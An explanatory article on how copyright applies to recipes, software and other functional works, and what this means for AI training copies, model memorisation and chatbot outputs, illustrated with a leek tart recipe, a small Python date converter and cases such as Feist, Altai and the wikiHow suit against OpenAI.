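# Copyright in recipes, software and other functional works: what it means for AI training data and outputs

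## What copyright protects in a useful text, and where AI copies it

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. It protects the author's expression but not the underlying ideas, facts or methods, a division lawyers call the idea-expression line. That line is harder to draw in functional works such as recipes, computer programs, repair manuals and technical standards, whose main purpose is to get something done. People value these works largely for the parts that copyright doesn't protect, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train their systems on enormous quantities of them.

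Suppose a food blogger posts a recipe for leek tart. The page has a few paragraphs about her aunt's kitchen, two photographs she took, a list of nine ingredients with quantities, five short steps, and a remark in her own words on why the leeks need salting an hour before cooking. An AI company's crawler, an automatic program that downloads web pages, saves the page. The company cleans the text, adds it to a training set and trains a language model on it. Months later, someone asks the company's chatbot for a leek tart recipe and gets the same ingredients and quantities, with the same steps in different words.

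Copyright law considers each act in this story separately, and the answers differ. The saved page, the cleaned text and the version the company loads onto its training machines are all copies, and each includes the passage about the aunt's kitchen as well as the quantities. Whether the trained model contains a copy depends on what it can reproduce. The chatbot's answer is the only act the blogger is likely to see, but it is probably her weakest ground for a claim because it repeats the dish and none of her prose.

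The blogger's copyright covers her story, her photographs and probably her remark about salting leeks, but almost certainly not the quantities and bare steps. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's circular *Works Not Protected by Copyright*, a recipe's registration can cover the written explanation and any photographs the applicant owns, but not the ingredient list, the process or the finished dish. The Office would refuse to register a Caesar dressing recipe with eleven ingredients and three terse instructions. The remark about leeks has a better chance because the Office accepts that a recipe may qualify if it creatively explains how or why to do something.

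### The idea-expression line

American courts trace the line between a text and the system it describes to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1879 decision in *Baker v. Selden*. Charles Selden had published a book explaining a bookkeeping system that showed the accounts for a day, a week or a month on one page or two facing pages. The book included blank forms, with ruled lines and headings, to show how the system worked. Baker sold account books that used substantially the same system, but with the columns arranged differently and different headings. Selden's side argued that nobody could use the system without ruling more or less the same lines, so the copyright in the forms had to cover the system too.

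The Court disagreed. An exclusive right over a method comes from a patent, which the Patent Office grants only after examining the claim. Nobody examines a book for the novelty of what it teaches, so Justice Bradley wrote that giving its author an exclusive right over the method would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public". He gave the example of a physician who publishes a book on a useful mixture. The physician may stop others from printing the book, but he gives the mixture to the public unless he patents it. Where people cannot practise an art without using the book's diagrams, or similar ones, those diagrams are "necessary incidents to the art" and the public may use them too.

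Bradley made the forms free for practical use, but he did not extend that freedom to publishing them in other works that explain the art. He thought a rival textbook using the same methods of statement would undoubtedly infringe. When a chatbot explains bookkeeping or baking, it is closer to the rival textbook than to Baker's account books. Its answer on leek tart is safe if it uses different words from its source, or words that anyone describing the method would have to use, but not merely because its subject is a method.

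Congress wrote the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act of 1976, which withholds protection from any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author uses to describe or embody it. Congress meant this to restate the existing law. The influence of the bookkeeping case shows in the Copyright Office's examples of unprotected blank forms, which include account books. The federal regulation on *Material not subject to copyright* also bars registration of a "mere listing of ingredients or contents".

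Outside the United States, the common reference point is the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (1994), or TRIPS, which sets minimum standards for WTO members. Under Article 9(2), copyright protects the way something is expressed but not "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such". This list is shorter than the American one and doesn't mention systems or processes. Because of the words "as such", national courts must decide when a claimant is seeking rights over a method and when only over one statement of it. Article 10 requires members to protect computer programs as literary works, so copyright covers the text of a program but not its method of operation.

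### Originality, merger and thin protection

A text can also fall outside copyright because its author added nothing original. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, refused to license its white pages to Feist, which published a directory for a wider area. Feist used them anyway, and 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in its book matched Rural's exactly. Four of those were fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect copying. Rural still lost. Justice O'Connor defined an original work as one that its author created independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity, and the Court found that Rural's alphabetical list of subscribers lacked that creativity.

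One consequence for training data is that effort does not create copyright protection. A blogger who tested her tart forty times has no better claim to the quantities than one who guessed them. Another is that proving copying is not enough to prove infringement. If a typo from the blog resurfaces in a chatbot's answer, that may be good evidence that the developer trained on the page, but the blogger must still show that the developer copied something original to her.

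Original wording can still get little protection, or none. Under the doctrine of merger, copyright does not cover the wording when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. For example, there are few ways to tell a cook to bake something for 40 minutes at 180°C. The Copyright Alliance's *Are Recipes and Cookbooks Protected by Copyright?* gives merger as the reason ingredient lists are unprotected. The Alliance represents rights holders, so this concession carries some weight. The Copyright Office rejects the Caesar dressing's instructions for a different reason, which is that they lack creativity. Originality depends on what the author contributed, whereas merger depends on how many other ways people have to express the idea, so a witty sentence can be original and still merge with its idea.

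Scènes à faire are the standard elements of a given kind of work, such as "preheat the oven" at the top of a baking recipe. The term comes from the theatre, where it means the scenes that a plot makes unavoidable. A work has thin protection when it consists mostly of material anyone may use and the author's contribution lies in choosing or ordering it. Only near-identical copying then infringes. The editor of a collection of sixty old soup recipes could probably stop a rival from reprinting the same sixty in the same order, but not from taking forty of them and arranging them differently.

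### How a model learns, and where the copies arise

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) is a useful and fairly detailed guide to the training process and the copies it involves. The Office issued it in a pre-publication version, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026) that even a final version would not be binding law.

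A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Software first turns text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Given "slice the leeks and", an untrained model gives "salt" no higher a probability than "Tuesday". The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that the blogger actually wrote more probable in that context. It does the same for every token in the page and in vast numbers of other texts. Most of what the model retains is patterns common to many texts, so it can write a recipe that nobody has written before. But the model is trained to predict the author's exact next token, and when a particular sequence is common enough, the most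 likely continuation is the original. The Office borrows an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in which a model will most likely continue "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star".

Developers first copy works when they collect training data. They download the works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and make filtered subsets. Most of those who commented on the point to the U.S. Copyright Office accepted, or did not dispute, that these steps involve the author's right of reproduction. Deleting the files afterwards does not change this. Training adds another copy on fast storage, then brief copies as the machines feed text to the model in batches. Those brief copies may not count, because American law requires a copy to last for more than a "transitory duration", and one federal appeals court found that a buffer holding each piece of a television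 programme for no more than 1.2 seconds did not meet the requirement. Whether they count probably matters little, because developers have already made longer-lived copies.

Whether the weights also contain copies is disputed. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion fill 4 gigabytes, against about 80,000 gigabytes for the training images, and that no compression could fit all of that in. At that ratio, 20,000 to one, a model cannot store its whole training set, but it could still store some of it. The Office reasoned that if a model can generate a near copy of a training example, and the prompt did not supply the expression, then the expression must exist in the weights in some form, much as a JPEG file holds a picture as a list of coefficients. Researchers call this ability to reproduce training passages closely memorisation.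 In the Office's view, copying the weights infringes only where the model has memorised substantial protected expression from the work in dispute.

Two early American rulings are consistent with that test. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* the judge called the claim that the models themselves were infringing works "nonsensical", but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the models could output copies of their books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* the judge let a claim over the weights go forward, based on allegations that protected elements remained inside the model. If claimants win on this point, that will also affect anyone who downloads the weights, since downloading them copies whatever they contain.

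Outputs are the easiest copies to check, because a user can compare them with the original. Generative models have produced near-exact replicas of film stills and of text from news stories, and the Office considers such outputs likely infringements. Many chatbots also look up material while they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes new copies of the pages they retrieve, regardless of what the model has memorised. The company might therefore copy the leek tart page again when the stranger asks for it.

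### Fair use and the order of questions

Some copying of protected material is lawful without a licence. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which the defendant has to prove. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors: what the copying was for, including whether it was commercial and whether it served a new purpose; the kind of work copied, since courts allow more copying of factual works than of fiction; how much the copier took and how important that part was; and how the use affects the original's market or value. Courts have no formula for combining these factors. The Supreme Court has also held that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. A court could therefore accept the copying of the leek tart page for training but find that an output reprinting the passage about the aunt's kitchen infringes copyright.

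A judge with a dispute, or a manager with a dataset, can take the matter in this order:

1. Which parts of the work does copyright protect?
2. Did the developer have a licence or a legal defence for the copies it made in collecting the work and training on it? In the United States that usually means fair use. Some other countries have a text and data mining exception, a statutory permission to copy works for automated analysis on certain conditions.
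3. Does the model hold the protected parts, or does its output reproduce them?
4. Does some other right, such as a contract, a patent or a trade secret, restrict the material even where copyright leaves it free?

The manager then has to turn the answers into rules about what goes into the training set and what stays out.

The first question is what copyright protects, because the later answers depend on it. In *Feist* the Court required a claimant to prove a valid copyright and the copying of original elements. If the copier took only unprotected material, there is no infringement for a defence to excuse. Likewise, a resemblance between the blog and the chatbot's recipe counts only where it involves protected wording. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), a dispute over an AI search tool and Westlaw's summaries of legal points, the Third Circuit also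 put originality before fair use when it framed the case.

Courts do not always decide what copyright protects before ruling on fair use. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court assumed for argument's sake that copyright covered the software code at issue and decided the case on fair use alone. The ruling ended the lawsuit but left it as unclear as before which parts of software copyright protects.

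A data manager can seldom clear a whole web page on the first question, because pages like the blogger's mix protected and unprotected material. Stripping the page down to ingredients and bare steps keeps the blogger's prose out of the training run, which makes the model much less likely to repeat it. But the crawler has already copied the page, and that copy needs its own licence or defence.

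## Separating the method from the wording in a recipe

To reduce the leek tart page to what is free to use, someone first has to decide line by line what the blogger's copyright covers. American courts have done this with recipes several times, mostly in disputes between publishers or former business partners, and they agree on nearly all of it. The uncertain part is whether copyright protects instructions written with some style.

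The leading decision is *Publications International, Limited v. Meredith Corporation* (1996), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. In 1988 Meredith published a book of fifty recipes using Dannon yogurt. It later accused Publications International of copying from the book in twelve publications, two of which had 22 of the recipes each. The titles matched and the dishes would have turned out much the same, but the ingredient lists and directions differed somewhat. Before any trial, a judge ordered Publications International to stop selling anything that contained any of 26 named recipes and to recall its unsold copies.

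The appeals court lifted the order because Meredith had almost no chance of winning. It treated the ingredient list for a curried turkey and peanut salad as a statement of facts, and the directions as a procedure, process or system under section 102(b). Meredith's compilation copyright in the book covered only the manner and order of presenting the recipes, and the rival books arranged theirs differently. The judges thought copyright might still cover some recipes, such as those where a cook adds musings about the spiritual nature of cooking, memories that a smell brings back, or advice on wine and suitable music.

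The reasoning about directions is the weak point, because Section 102(b) lets everyone use a procedure but doesn't necessarily let them copy the words describing it. The Supreme Court distinguished a procedure from its description in the bookkeeping case, and the U.S. Copyright Office does the same when it registers recipes. The distinction didn't affect the outcome of the yogurt case, because Meredith's directions were bare and the rival's wording was different, but it matters when someone copies the steps word for word, as a language model sometimes will.

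### Steps copied word for word

That situation came before Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, in November 2021. Chloe Coscarelli, a vegan chef, had fallen out with ESquared Hospitality, her partner in a restaurant chain called By Chloe. She sued over recipes that had appeared on the business's website, alleging that the defendants had taken the ingredients and steps nearly verbatim. One was for peanut butter dog treats. Eric Goldman's blog post *Recipes Aren't Copyrightable, No Matter How "Exciting" They Are* reprints that recipe, and doing so is lawful if the ruling is right.

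She lost without a trial. Furman held that copyright plainly did not cover the list and the directions. It might have covered her commentary about the "tail-waggin' and lip-smackin'" when her dogs smell the treats baking, but she did not claim that anyone had copied that. She also argued that her recipes were exciting and unique, unlike the simple ones in the earlier cases. IP & Media Law Updates' *Vegan Dog Treats and Copyright* explains that this argument failed because copyright does not protect facts, even novel ones. She could not rely on thin protection for her selection and arrangement of the material either, because the two sides' layouts and colour schemes were entirely different.

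The ruling is the closest American precedent for a chatbot that repeats somebody's method, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, and the dog treat steps are very plain (mix the flour, water, peanut butter and molasses; bake for 20 minutes). A Texas court had earlier considered livelier writing in a dispute over *Cowboy Chow*. According to the National Law Review, that judge found the recipes arguably "infused with light-hearted or helpful commentary" and refused to rule for the alleged infringer without a trial. The two decisions are compatible, because a cook who writes jokes into the method has a much better case than Coscarelli had if the copier takes the jokes too.

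### Titles, photographs and the choice of dishes

The Copyright Office does not register names, titles or short phrases, so anyone may call a dish Crunchy Tuna Waldorf Salad. It also refuses claims to a page's general layout. Its guidance gives the example of a pie cookbook whose author claims the text, the photographs and the "compilation of ingredients". The Office accepts the claims to the text and photographs but rejects the claim to the compilation. Photographs have the most secure protection on a recipe page, because nobody needs a particular picture of a pie to bake one. Lawsuits over them have been uncommon, though. *Vegetarian Ethiopian Cookbook Copyright Lawsuit Turns Sour*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says that rival cookbooks rarely copy the photos.

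It is harder to claim copyright in the choice of dishes. An older leaflet from the U.S. Copyright Office says that protection may extend to a combination of recipes, as in a cookbook. *Tomaydo-Tomahhdo, LLC v. Vozary*, an Ohio dispute that the Sixth Circuit decided in 2015, shows how limited that protection can be. Rosemarie Carroll and Larry Moore had run a restaurant together. Moore devised the recipes by trial and error, with help from a group of tasters. Carroll bought him out in 2007 for about $250,000, and he agreed to return all copies of the recipes. In 2011 he opened a catering business. Carroll then assembled the old recipes into a book, applied to register it in February 2014 and sued sixteen days later, alleging that Moore's new business was using the recipes.

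The court began by removing everything unoriginal, a step lawyers call filtration. It excluded the ingredient lists as facts and the instructions as functional directions. That left the selection and arrangement of a menu of sandwiches, salads, pizza and chicken wings. Carroll's side argued that they had deliberately chosen each item and coordinated it with the others, but the judges found that she had described how cooks develop recipes and had identified nothing creative in the selection. The book therefore had no protection as a compilation, and there was nothing to compare with Moore's menu. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent. The trial court had also declined to hear Carroll's breach of contract and trade secret claims, which may have suited her complaint better because Moore had signed an agreement about the recipes.

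A more personal selection could have a stronger claim to copyright than that menu, but copyright would still not cover the book's theme. *The Sneaky Chef* and Jessica Seinfeld's *Deceptively Delicious* both teach parents to hide vegetables in children's meals. Courthouse News' *Seinfeld's Wife Wins Cookbook Dispute* reports that when *The Sneaky Chef*'s author sued over Seinfeld's book, the federal appeals court in New York held that stockpiling purees for this purpose was an idea. Weak claims can also be expensive. In the Ethiopian cookbook case, the alleged copying was a few common words, and the judge dismissed the suit and ordered payment of the defendant's legal fees.

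### The argument that a dish is a work of art

Some scholars think the courts have been looking at the wrong thing. *On the Legal Consequences of Sauces*, a 2007 law review article by Christopher Buccafusco, argued that the cook's creation is the dish and that the recipe merely records it, much as a score records a piece of music. A score also tells a performer what to do, but nobody dismisses the music as a mere procedure. Thomas Keller, the Californian chef named in the article's subtitle, serves oysters with tapioca pearls as "Oysters and Pearls", and the pun makes it hard to call the combination purely practical.

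The usual reply, from Nimmer's treatise on copyright, which the Seventh Circuit quoted, is that functional considerations dictate the content of recipes. Nimmer concluded that recipes therefore lack originality in the copyright sense, even when the combination of ingredients is new. This argument applies better to the eggs in a leek tart, which set the filling, than to Keller's pun, which cooking does not require.

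A better objection to copyright in dishes is that the owner of a dish could stop other people from cooking and selling it for most of a century. Copyright arises without examination and lasts for decades after the author's death. The Supreme Court refused to give Selden this kind of monopoly over a useful art. Congress also listed music and choreography among the kinds of work it was protecting, but not food. American courts have shown little interest in the argument for protecting dishes, and Goldman's post mentions an appeals court ruling that a chicken sandwich is not eligible for copyright. Buccafusco himself doubted that chefs needed copyright as an incentive to invent. If courts ever accepted his view that dishes can be copyrighted, though, rewording a recipe would no longer make a chatbot's answer safe, because the answer would still convey the dish.

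### The leek tart, line by line

Here is the blogger's page in full, with the result of filtration for each line.

| On the page | Hers? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Title: "My Aunt's Leek Tart" | No | A short phrase |
| "My aunt kept her leeks in the bath, because nothing else in the flat was long enough. On Fridays we washed at the sink." (and two more paragraphs) | Yes | Her telling of the story, though not the facts in it |
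| Two photographs | Yes | She took them |
| 4 large leeks, 1 tsp salt, 30 g butter, 320 g shortcrust pastry, 1 tbsp mustard, 3 eggs, 200 ml cream, 100 g Gruyère, a little nutmeg | No | Facts, in the order the steps use them |
| "Salt the leeks an hour ahead. They are going to cry, and they should do it in the colander and not in your pastry." | Probably | The advice is free, but other cooks would phrase it differently |
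| 1. "Slice the leeks and salt them. After an hour, squeeze them dry." | No | A plain direction |
| 2. "Soften them in the butter for 15 minutes." | No | A plain direction |
| 3. "Line a 23 cm tin with the pastry and spread the mustard over it." | No | A plain direction |
| 4. "Beat the eggs, cream, cheese and nutmeg, add the leeks and fill the tin." | No | A plain direction |
| 5. "Bake for 40 minutes at 180°C." | No | Hardly any other way to say it |
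| A link to "Twelve suppers from my aunt's flat, in the order I learned them" | Thinly | The choice and order are hers, but not the individual suppers |

Once the method is set aside, the protectable material is roughly the text that readers skip to reach the recipe. The remark about salting is the only passage where the useful content and the writing are hard to separate. A court could treat it as the kind of creative explanation of how or why to do something that the Copyright Office accepts as copyrightable. It could also decide that copying two sentences is too little to matter, particularly if the rest of the page was not copied.

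### Three chatbot answers

Suppose the chatbot gives the same nine ingredients in the same quantities but explains the method in new words, for example by saying to toss the sliced leeks with salt, let them drain for an hour and press out the water. This does not infringe. Filtration has already excluded everything the answer shares with the page, and the facts are almost the same as in the yogurt case, where the rival's directions differed in much the same way. A judge would have reason to find infringement only if the rewording carried over something from the lines that survived filtration. A chatbot that advised letting the leeks "weep in the sieve, not the crust" would have changed most of the words but kept the joke, and copyright can cover a close paraphrase of that kind.

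In the second answer the chatbot repeats the five steps nearly verbatim, changing "soften" to "sweat" and leaving out the remark about crying leeks. Under Furman's reasoning the blogger loses again, and probably should, because her steps are as terse as the Caesar dressing instructions that the Copyright Office would refuse to register. But this result is less certain than the first. A judge who distinguished a procedure from its description would ask whether her sentences had any authorship in them, and might find some if she had written the steps the way she wrote the remark. Courts could also compare the recipes differently. For five decades the appeals court for California and the other western states has used a test that looks at the "total concept and feel" of two works, though Copyhype (2026), a copyright news site, reported in June that the full court would reconsider it. A jury going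 by overall feel might give more weight than Furman did to how similar the two recipes look on the page.

In the third answer, the chatbot introduces the recipe with the blogger's whole story about her aunt's bath, the leeks and the Friday washing at the sink, word for word. That copies protected expression, so it infringes unless the company has a defence such as fair use, even though the recipe itself is free to copy. A judge could see it differently if the chatbot took only a sentence or retold the episode in its own words. The blogger presented the story as true, and copyright does not protect the facts in it, such as the aunt keeping leeks in a bath.

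### What AI search has done to recipe writers

Most recipe writers' complaints are closer to the first answer. Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results and also offers a conversational version of search called AI Mode. In November 2025 Bloomberg spoke to 22 independent food creators about the effects, as Tangermann recounts in *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet*. Many reported losing between 30% and 80% of their Google traffic, according to Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers*. Carrie Forrest of Clean Eating Kitchen said she had lost 80% of her traffic and revenue in two years and had laid off her team. Adam Gallagher of Inspired Taste complained of "Frankenstein recipes", in which Google joined his ingredients to a competitor's instructions, even when people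 searched for his site by name.

Food bloggers also objected to the quality of the AI versions. Eb Gargano, who runs Easy Peasy Foodie and whose traffic had fallen by 40% in a year, found an AI version of her Christmas cake. According to The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025), it called for baking a six-inch cake for three to four hours at 160°C, which she predicted would turn it to charcoal. Other bloggers found websites that had copied their whole catalogues, with reworded instructions, altered photographs and, in some cases, synthetic pictures of the bloggers' families.

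These figures come from the creators themselves, and the people most upset were probably the most willing to talk. The figures don't separate the effect of AI summaries from changes in Google's rankings or in what people search for. Google called the summaries a helpful starting point and said people still click through to recipes. It also said it wants to send people to sites with a good user experience, which Tangermann reads as a criticism of cluttered food blogs. The losses extend beyond cooking. VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, describes a "total collapse" of Google search traffic that has also hit his news site, Axios.

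In June 2026 Google began putting links to recipe sites at the top of AI Mode answers, with creators' names, ratings and ingredient counts (Southern, 2026, *Google Puts Recipe Links At Top Of AI Mode Responses*). In December 2026 Schwartz, in *Google AI Mode Showing Recipe Carousels For Unbranded Queries*, found recipe cards appearing for generic searches such as "butter sandwich recipe" too. The links may not bring readers back, because a cook who already has the quantities and the oven temperature has little reason to click.

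Copyright does little about any of this because recipe writers earn advertising money from readers who come for the quantities and method, but they own only other parts of the page, such as the story. An AI summary can supply the quantities and method without copying the story. A Frankenstein recipe may be a bad recipe, but it combines one cook's facts with another's procedure, and copyright protects neither. Gallagher's complaint that Google's newer recipe graphics remix creators' photographs is legally more promising. So are complaints about the cloned catalogues, where the copier has taken pictures and perhaps whole selections of dishes along with the instructions.

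A publisher can also sue over the copying an AI company does to produce its answers. In August 2026 wikiHow, a website of how-to instructions, sued OpenAI, and the case may show how well such a claim works for a publisher of methods. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *wikiHow sues OpenAI for copyright infringement* (2026) lists separate claims over copying for inputs and over responses to users. IPWatchdog's *WikiHow Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Use of Its How-To Library* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's crawlers reached the site 148,529 times between May and July 2026, although wikiHow had instructed the company's main crawler not to visit in 2023. The case is still pending. On outputs, wikiHow will face the same filtration as the cookbook authors did, except where the answers reproduce its illustrations or its more distinctive explanations.

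### Credit among cooks

Cooks managed without much copyright for a long time, partly because they had their own rules. Emmanuelle Fauchart and Eric von Hippel studied these rules among accomplished French chefs in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems* (2008). They interviewed a few chefs and then surveyed a larger group by post. About a hundred replied, roughly a fifth of those who received the questionnaire.

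The chefs recognised three obligations. A chef should not copy a colleague's innovation exactly, should not pass on a colleague's secret without permission, and should credit the creator of an important new recipe. The first is stricter than copyright, since it covers the dish itself. Chefs who broke the rules could expect criticism, and colleagues would stop sharing information with them. When the survey asked about hypothetical requests for help, the chefs were more willing to answer someone they expected to respect the rules.

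Because the response rate was so low, the study may overstate how widely chefs hold these views, and people tend to describe their own conduct generously. The study also covers an elite group of chefs, who know one another's signature dishes and care what the others think. A restaurant caught copying a famous chef's dessert loses the good opinion of people who might later share information with it.

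Recipe bloggers can't do much of this to a search engine. Google doesn't have to ask Gargano for her cake recipe, because she published it, and doesn't depend on her opinion of the company. AI Mode shows creators' names, which restores some of the credit a French chef would expect, but Google chose to add the names and can remove them. Bloggers can still refuse to share, and Tangermann writes that some are reconsidering whether to publish new recipes. If they stopped, they would lose their remaining readers without affecting the recipes already online.

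## Separating function from expression in software

Congress chose to protect a computer program's text as writing, even though the text, unlike a recipe, can be carried out by a computer without a cook. The Copyright Act defines literary works as works expressed in words, numbers or other symbols, with no test of literary merit. In 1980 Congress added a definition of a computer program as a set of instructions that a computer uses to bring about a certain result. Copyright therefore covers source code, which a programmer writes in a language such as Python, and object code, the ones and zeros that other software produces from the source code.

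Section 102(b) applies to programs as it does to recipes, so anyone may write a new program that performs the same function as an old one. The difficult cases concern what lawyers call the nonliteral elements, which lie between a program's function and its code. These include how the programmer divided the work into parts, what the parts pass to one another, and which commands a user types. A novelist can sue someone who takes the plot and changes every sentence, and software companies have wanted the same right over the organisation of their programs.

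### Whelan and the single idea

The first federal appeals court to rule on copyright in a program's structure gave the owner broad protection. Judge Becker (1986) wrote the opinion in *Whelan Associates Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory, Inc., et al.* for the Third Circuit. Elaine Whelan had written Dentalab, which handled orders, invoices and stock for Rand Jaslow's dental laboratory. Jaslow sold the program for her company on commission, then wrote his own version in a different programming language for smaller computers. Whelan's company did not accuse him of copying code, but its expert testified that most of the file structures and screens were virtually identical, and that five important routines, including order entry and invoicing, performed almost identically in both programs.

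Becker reasoned that the purpose of a useful work is its idea, and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. Dentalab's purpose was to run a dental laboratory efficiently. Rival programs did that with other structures, so Dentalab's structure wasn't necessary and copyright covered it. He also thought protecting structure rewarded the right work, because programmers spend most of their effort on it and only about a fifth of the cost goes into writing the code.

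The problem with Becker's reasoning is that the answer depends on how broadly a judge describes a work's purpose. If the purpose of the blogger's recipe is to make a leek tart, salting the leeks first would be her expression, because other cooks make leek tarts without that step. But Section 102(b) excludes the step from copyright as a procedure. Critics similarly argued that each routine in a program has its own purpose, so a program contains many ideas rather than one. Becker's argument from cost became much weaker in 1991, when the Supreme Court held in *Feist* that effort alone doesn't justify copyright.

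### The three steps of Altai

The test that most courts now use comes from Judge Walker's 1992 opinion in a New York case, *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* The case concerned a program that schedules jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, Adapter, translated the program's requests for whichever operating system the customer ran. Claude Arney, a programmer who had worked on Adapter, joined Altai in 1984 and secretly took the source code with him. About 30% of the code he wrote for Altai's equivalent, Oscar, came from Adapter.

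Nobody else at Altai knew that Arney had copied code from Adapter until Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai then locked his copy away, kept him out of the project and gave eight other programmers a description of what Oscar had to do. They rewrote Oscar in about six months. Altai accepted that the old version infringed and did not contest damages of $364,444. The appeal concerned the new version, which had almost no lines in common with Adapter but was organised in a similar way.

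Walker rejected Becker's approach and told trial courts to proceed in three steps, starting with abstraction. In this step, the court takes the owner's program apart, retracing the programmer's design steps in reverse, from the code to the overall purpose. The trial judge in *Altai* had looked at object code, source code, parameter lists (the information that one part of a program passes to another), the services the program needs from the operating system, and the general outline.

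In the next step, filtration, the court removes the ideas at each level, along with everything that efficiency dictated. Even if there are countless ways to write a routine, the expression merges with the idea when a sensible programmer would choose only one or two of them. The court also removes what outside factors dictated. Walker listed five: the computer's mechanical specifications, compatibility with other programs, manufacturers' design standards, the demands of the industry the program serves, and accepted programming practice. Greenspun, a software developer who has written about applying the test, gives the example of a program for a big company that uses a relational database and SQL, the usual language for querying it. Finally, the court removes anything already in the public domain.

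In the comparison, the court asks whether the defendant copied any of what remains after filtering and how important the copied part was to the owner's program as a whole. The court should filter the owner's program, because filtering the defendant's might lead it to overlook a small but vital piece of copying among the defendant's own work.

Computer Associates lost its copyright claim over the rewritten Oscar at every level of the program. The code was different. Only a few of the parameter lists and macros (single commands that set off a series of operations) resembled protected ones, and they contributed too little to matter. The operating system determined the list of services, and the two organisational charts were alike because they were obvious. Walker wrote that he expected his test to narrow protection for software. He sent back the claim that Altai had used trade secrets, because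 a rewrite can contain trade secrets without containing protected expression. Altai's new programmers had also worked without Adapter's code in front of them. When a rival must copy a program to study it, the question becomes whether the copying is fair use, as in *Sega v. Accolade*.

### A date converter, line by line

Suppose a volunteer at a county archive writes a short Python program to tidy the dates in old parish registers. It converts dates such as "3 Dec 1871", "3/12/1871" and "Michaelmas 1871" to a standard form and rates how reliable each one is.

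```python
import re

# The clerk is drunk until proved sober. Take down what he wrote,
# then say how far you would trust him with a candle.
MONTHS = "jan feb mar apr may jun jul aug sep oct nov dec".split()
DAYS = [31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31]
FEASTS = {"lady day": "25 mar", "midsummer": "24 jun",
          "michaelmas": "29 sep", "christmas": "25 dec"}

def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)

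def convert(entry):
    text, trust = entry.lower(), "sober"
    for feast, date in FEASTS.items():
        if feast in text:
            text, trust = text.replace(feast, date), "merry"
    d, m, y = re.split(r"[ /]+", text)
    d, y = int(d), int(y)
    m = int(m) if m.isdigit() else MONTHS.index(m[:3]) + 1
    if d > DAYS[m - 1] + (m == 2 and is_leap(y)):
        trust = "under the table"
    return f"{y:04}-{m:02}-{d:02}", trust
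```

An entry of "31/2/1871" comes back as 1871-02-31, under the table. Working through the levels from purpose down to code gives eleven elements.

| Element | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Putting register dates into one standard form | Idea | The purpose of the program |
| Grading each date by how far to trust it | Idea | Anyone may grade dates |
| Replace the feast day, split the entry, find the month, check the day | Efficiency | Each step needs the result of the one before |
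| The leap-year line | Efficiency | Short statements of the rule all come out much the same |
| Accepting each entry as a single piece of text | External | The archive's database supplies it that way |
| Writing the date as 1871-12-03 | External | The archive's catalogue takes no other format |
| Using `re`, Python's own text-matching library | External | Ordinary practice among Python programmers |
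| Names and lengths of the months | Public domain | Facts |
| Dates of the four feasts | Public domain | Facts |
| The comment about the clerk | Protected | His own words, and other programmers would write something else |
| The scale "sober", "merry", "under the table" | Protected, thinly | The words are free, but the choice of scale is his |

Two of the eleven survive, and the scale is doubtful because a court could treat three labels as short phrases. As with the leek tart, copyright mostly protects what the user could do without.

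If a chatbot answers a request for such a program with the same steps, the same leap-year line and the same feasts, but grades its dates high, medium and low, it has copied nothing that belongs to the volunteer. If it writes the program in JavaScript but includes the remark about the candle and the three stages of drunkenness, it has copied all of the volunteer's protected expression. The volunteer might still lose, because the court would then consider how much those few words mattered to the program.

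A similarity score would get both cases wrong. The program has twenty lines, not counting blanks, and the protected elements are on five of them. A copy that took the other fifteen exactly would score 75% on a tool that matches lines, and the JavaScript version would score close to zero. A high score is a good reason to filter the two files, but it can't replace filtering. It is also not strong evidence of copying where the matching parts are efficient ones, because, as Walker pointed out, programmers working separately on the same task often arrive at the same efficient structure. For example, a leap-year line in a chatbot's answer could have come from any of thousands of programs.

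### Filtering too little and filtering everything

A copyright owner who refuses to separate the protected parts of its software from the unprotected parts can lose the whole case, as SAS Institute did in the Federal Circuit's *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023). SAS sells software for analysing data, and its customers write their own short programs for it in the SAS Language. World Programming built a rival system that runs the same programs.

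SAS accused its rival of copying SAS's "input formats", meaning the vocabulary and syntax that customers use, and the "output designs" in which the results appear, but not any code.

The trial judge in Texas held a special hearing to determine which of these elements copyright protected. SAS's registrations gave it a presumption in its favour, which World Programming had to rebut first. World Programming showed that a 1976 version of the software was in the public domain, that many current formats were the same or nearly the same as the old ones, and that other elements were mathematics, open-source material or conventional tables and graphs. SAS then had to identify the protected elements that remained. It insisted instead that the whole was creative, and its expert did not filter out any unprotected elements. The judge excluded the expert's report and dismissed the case.

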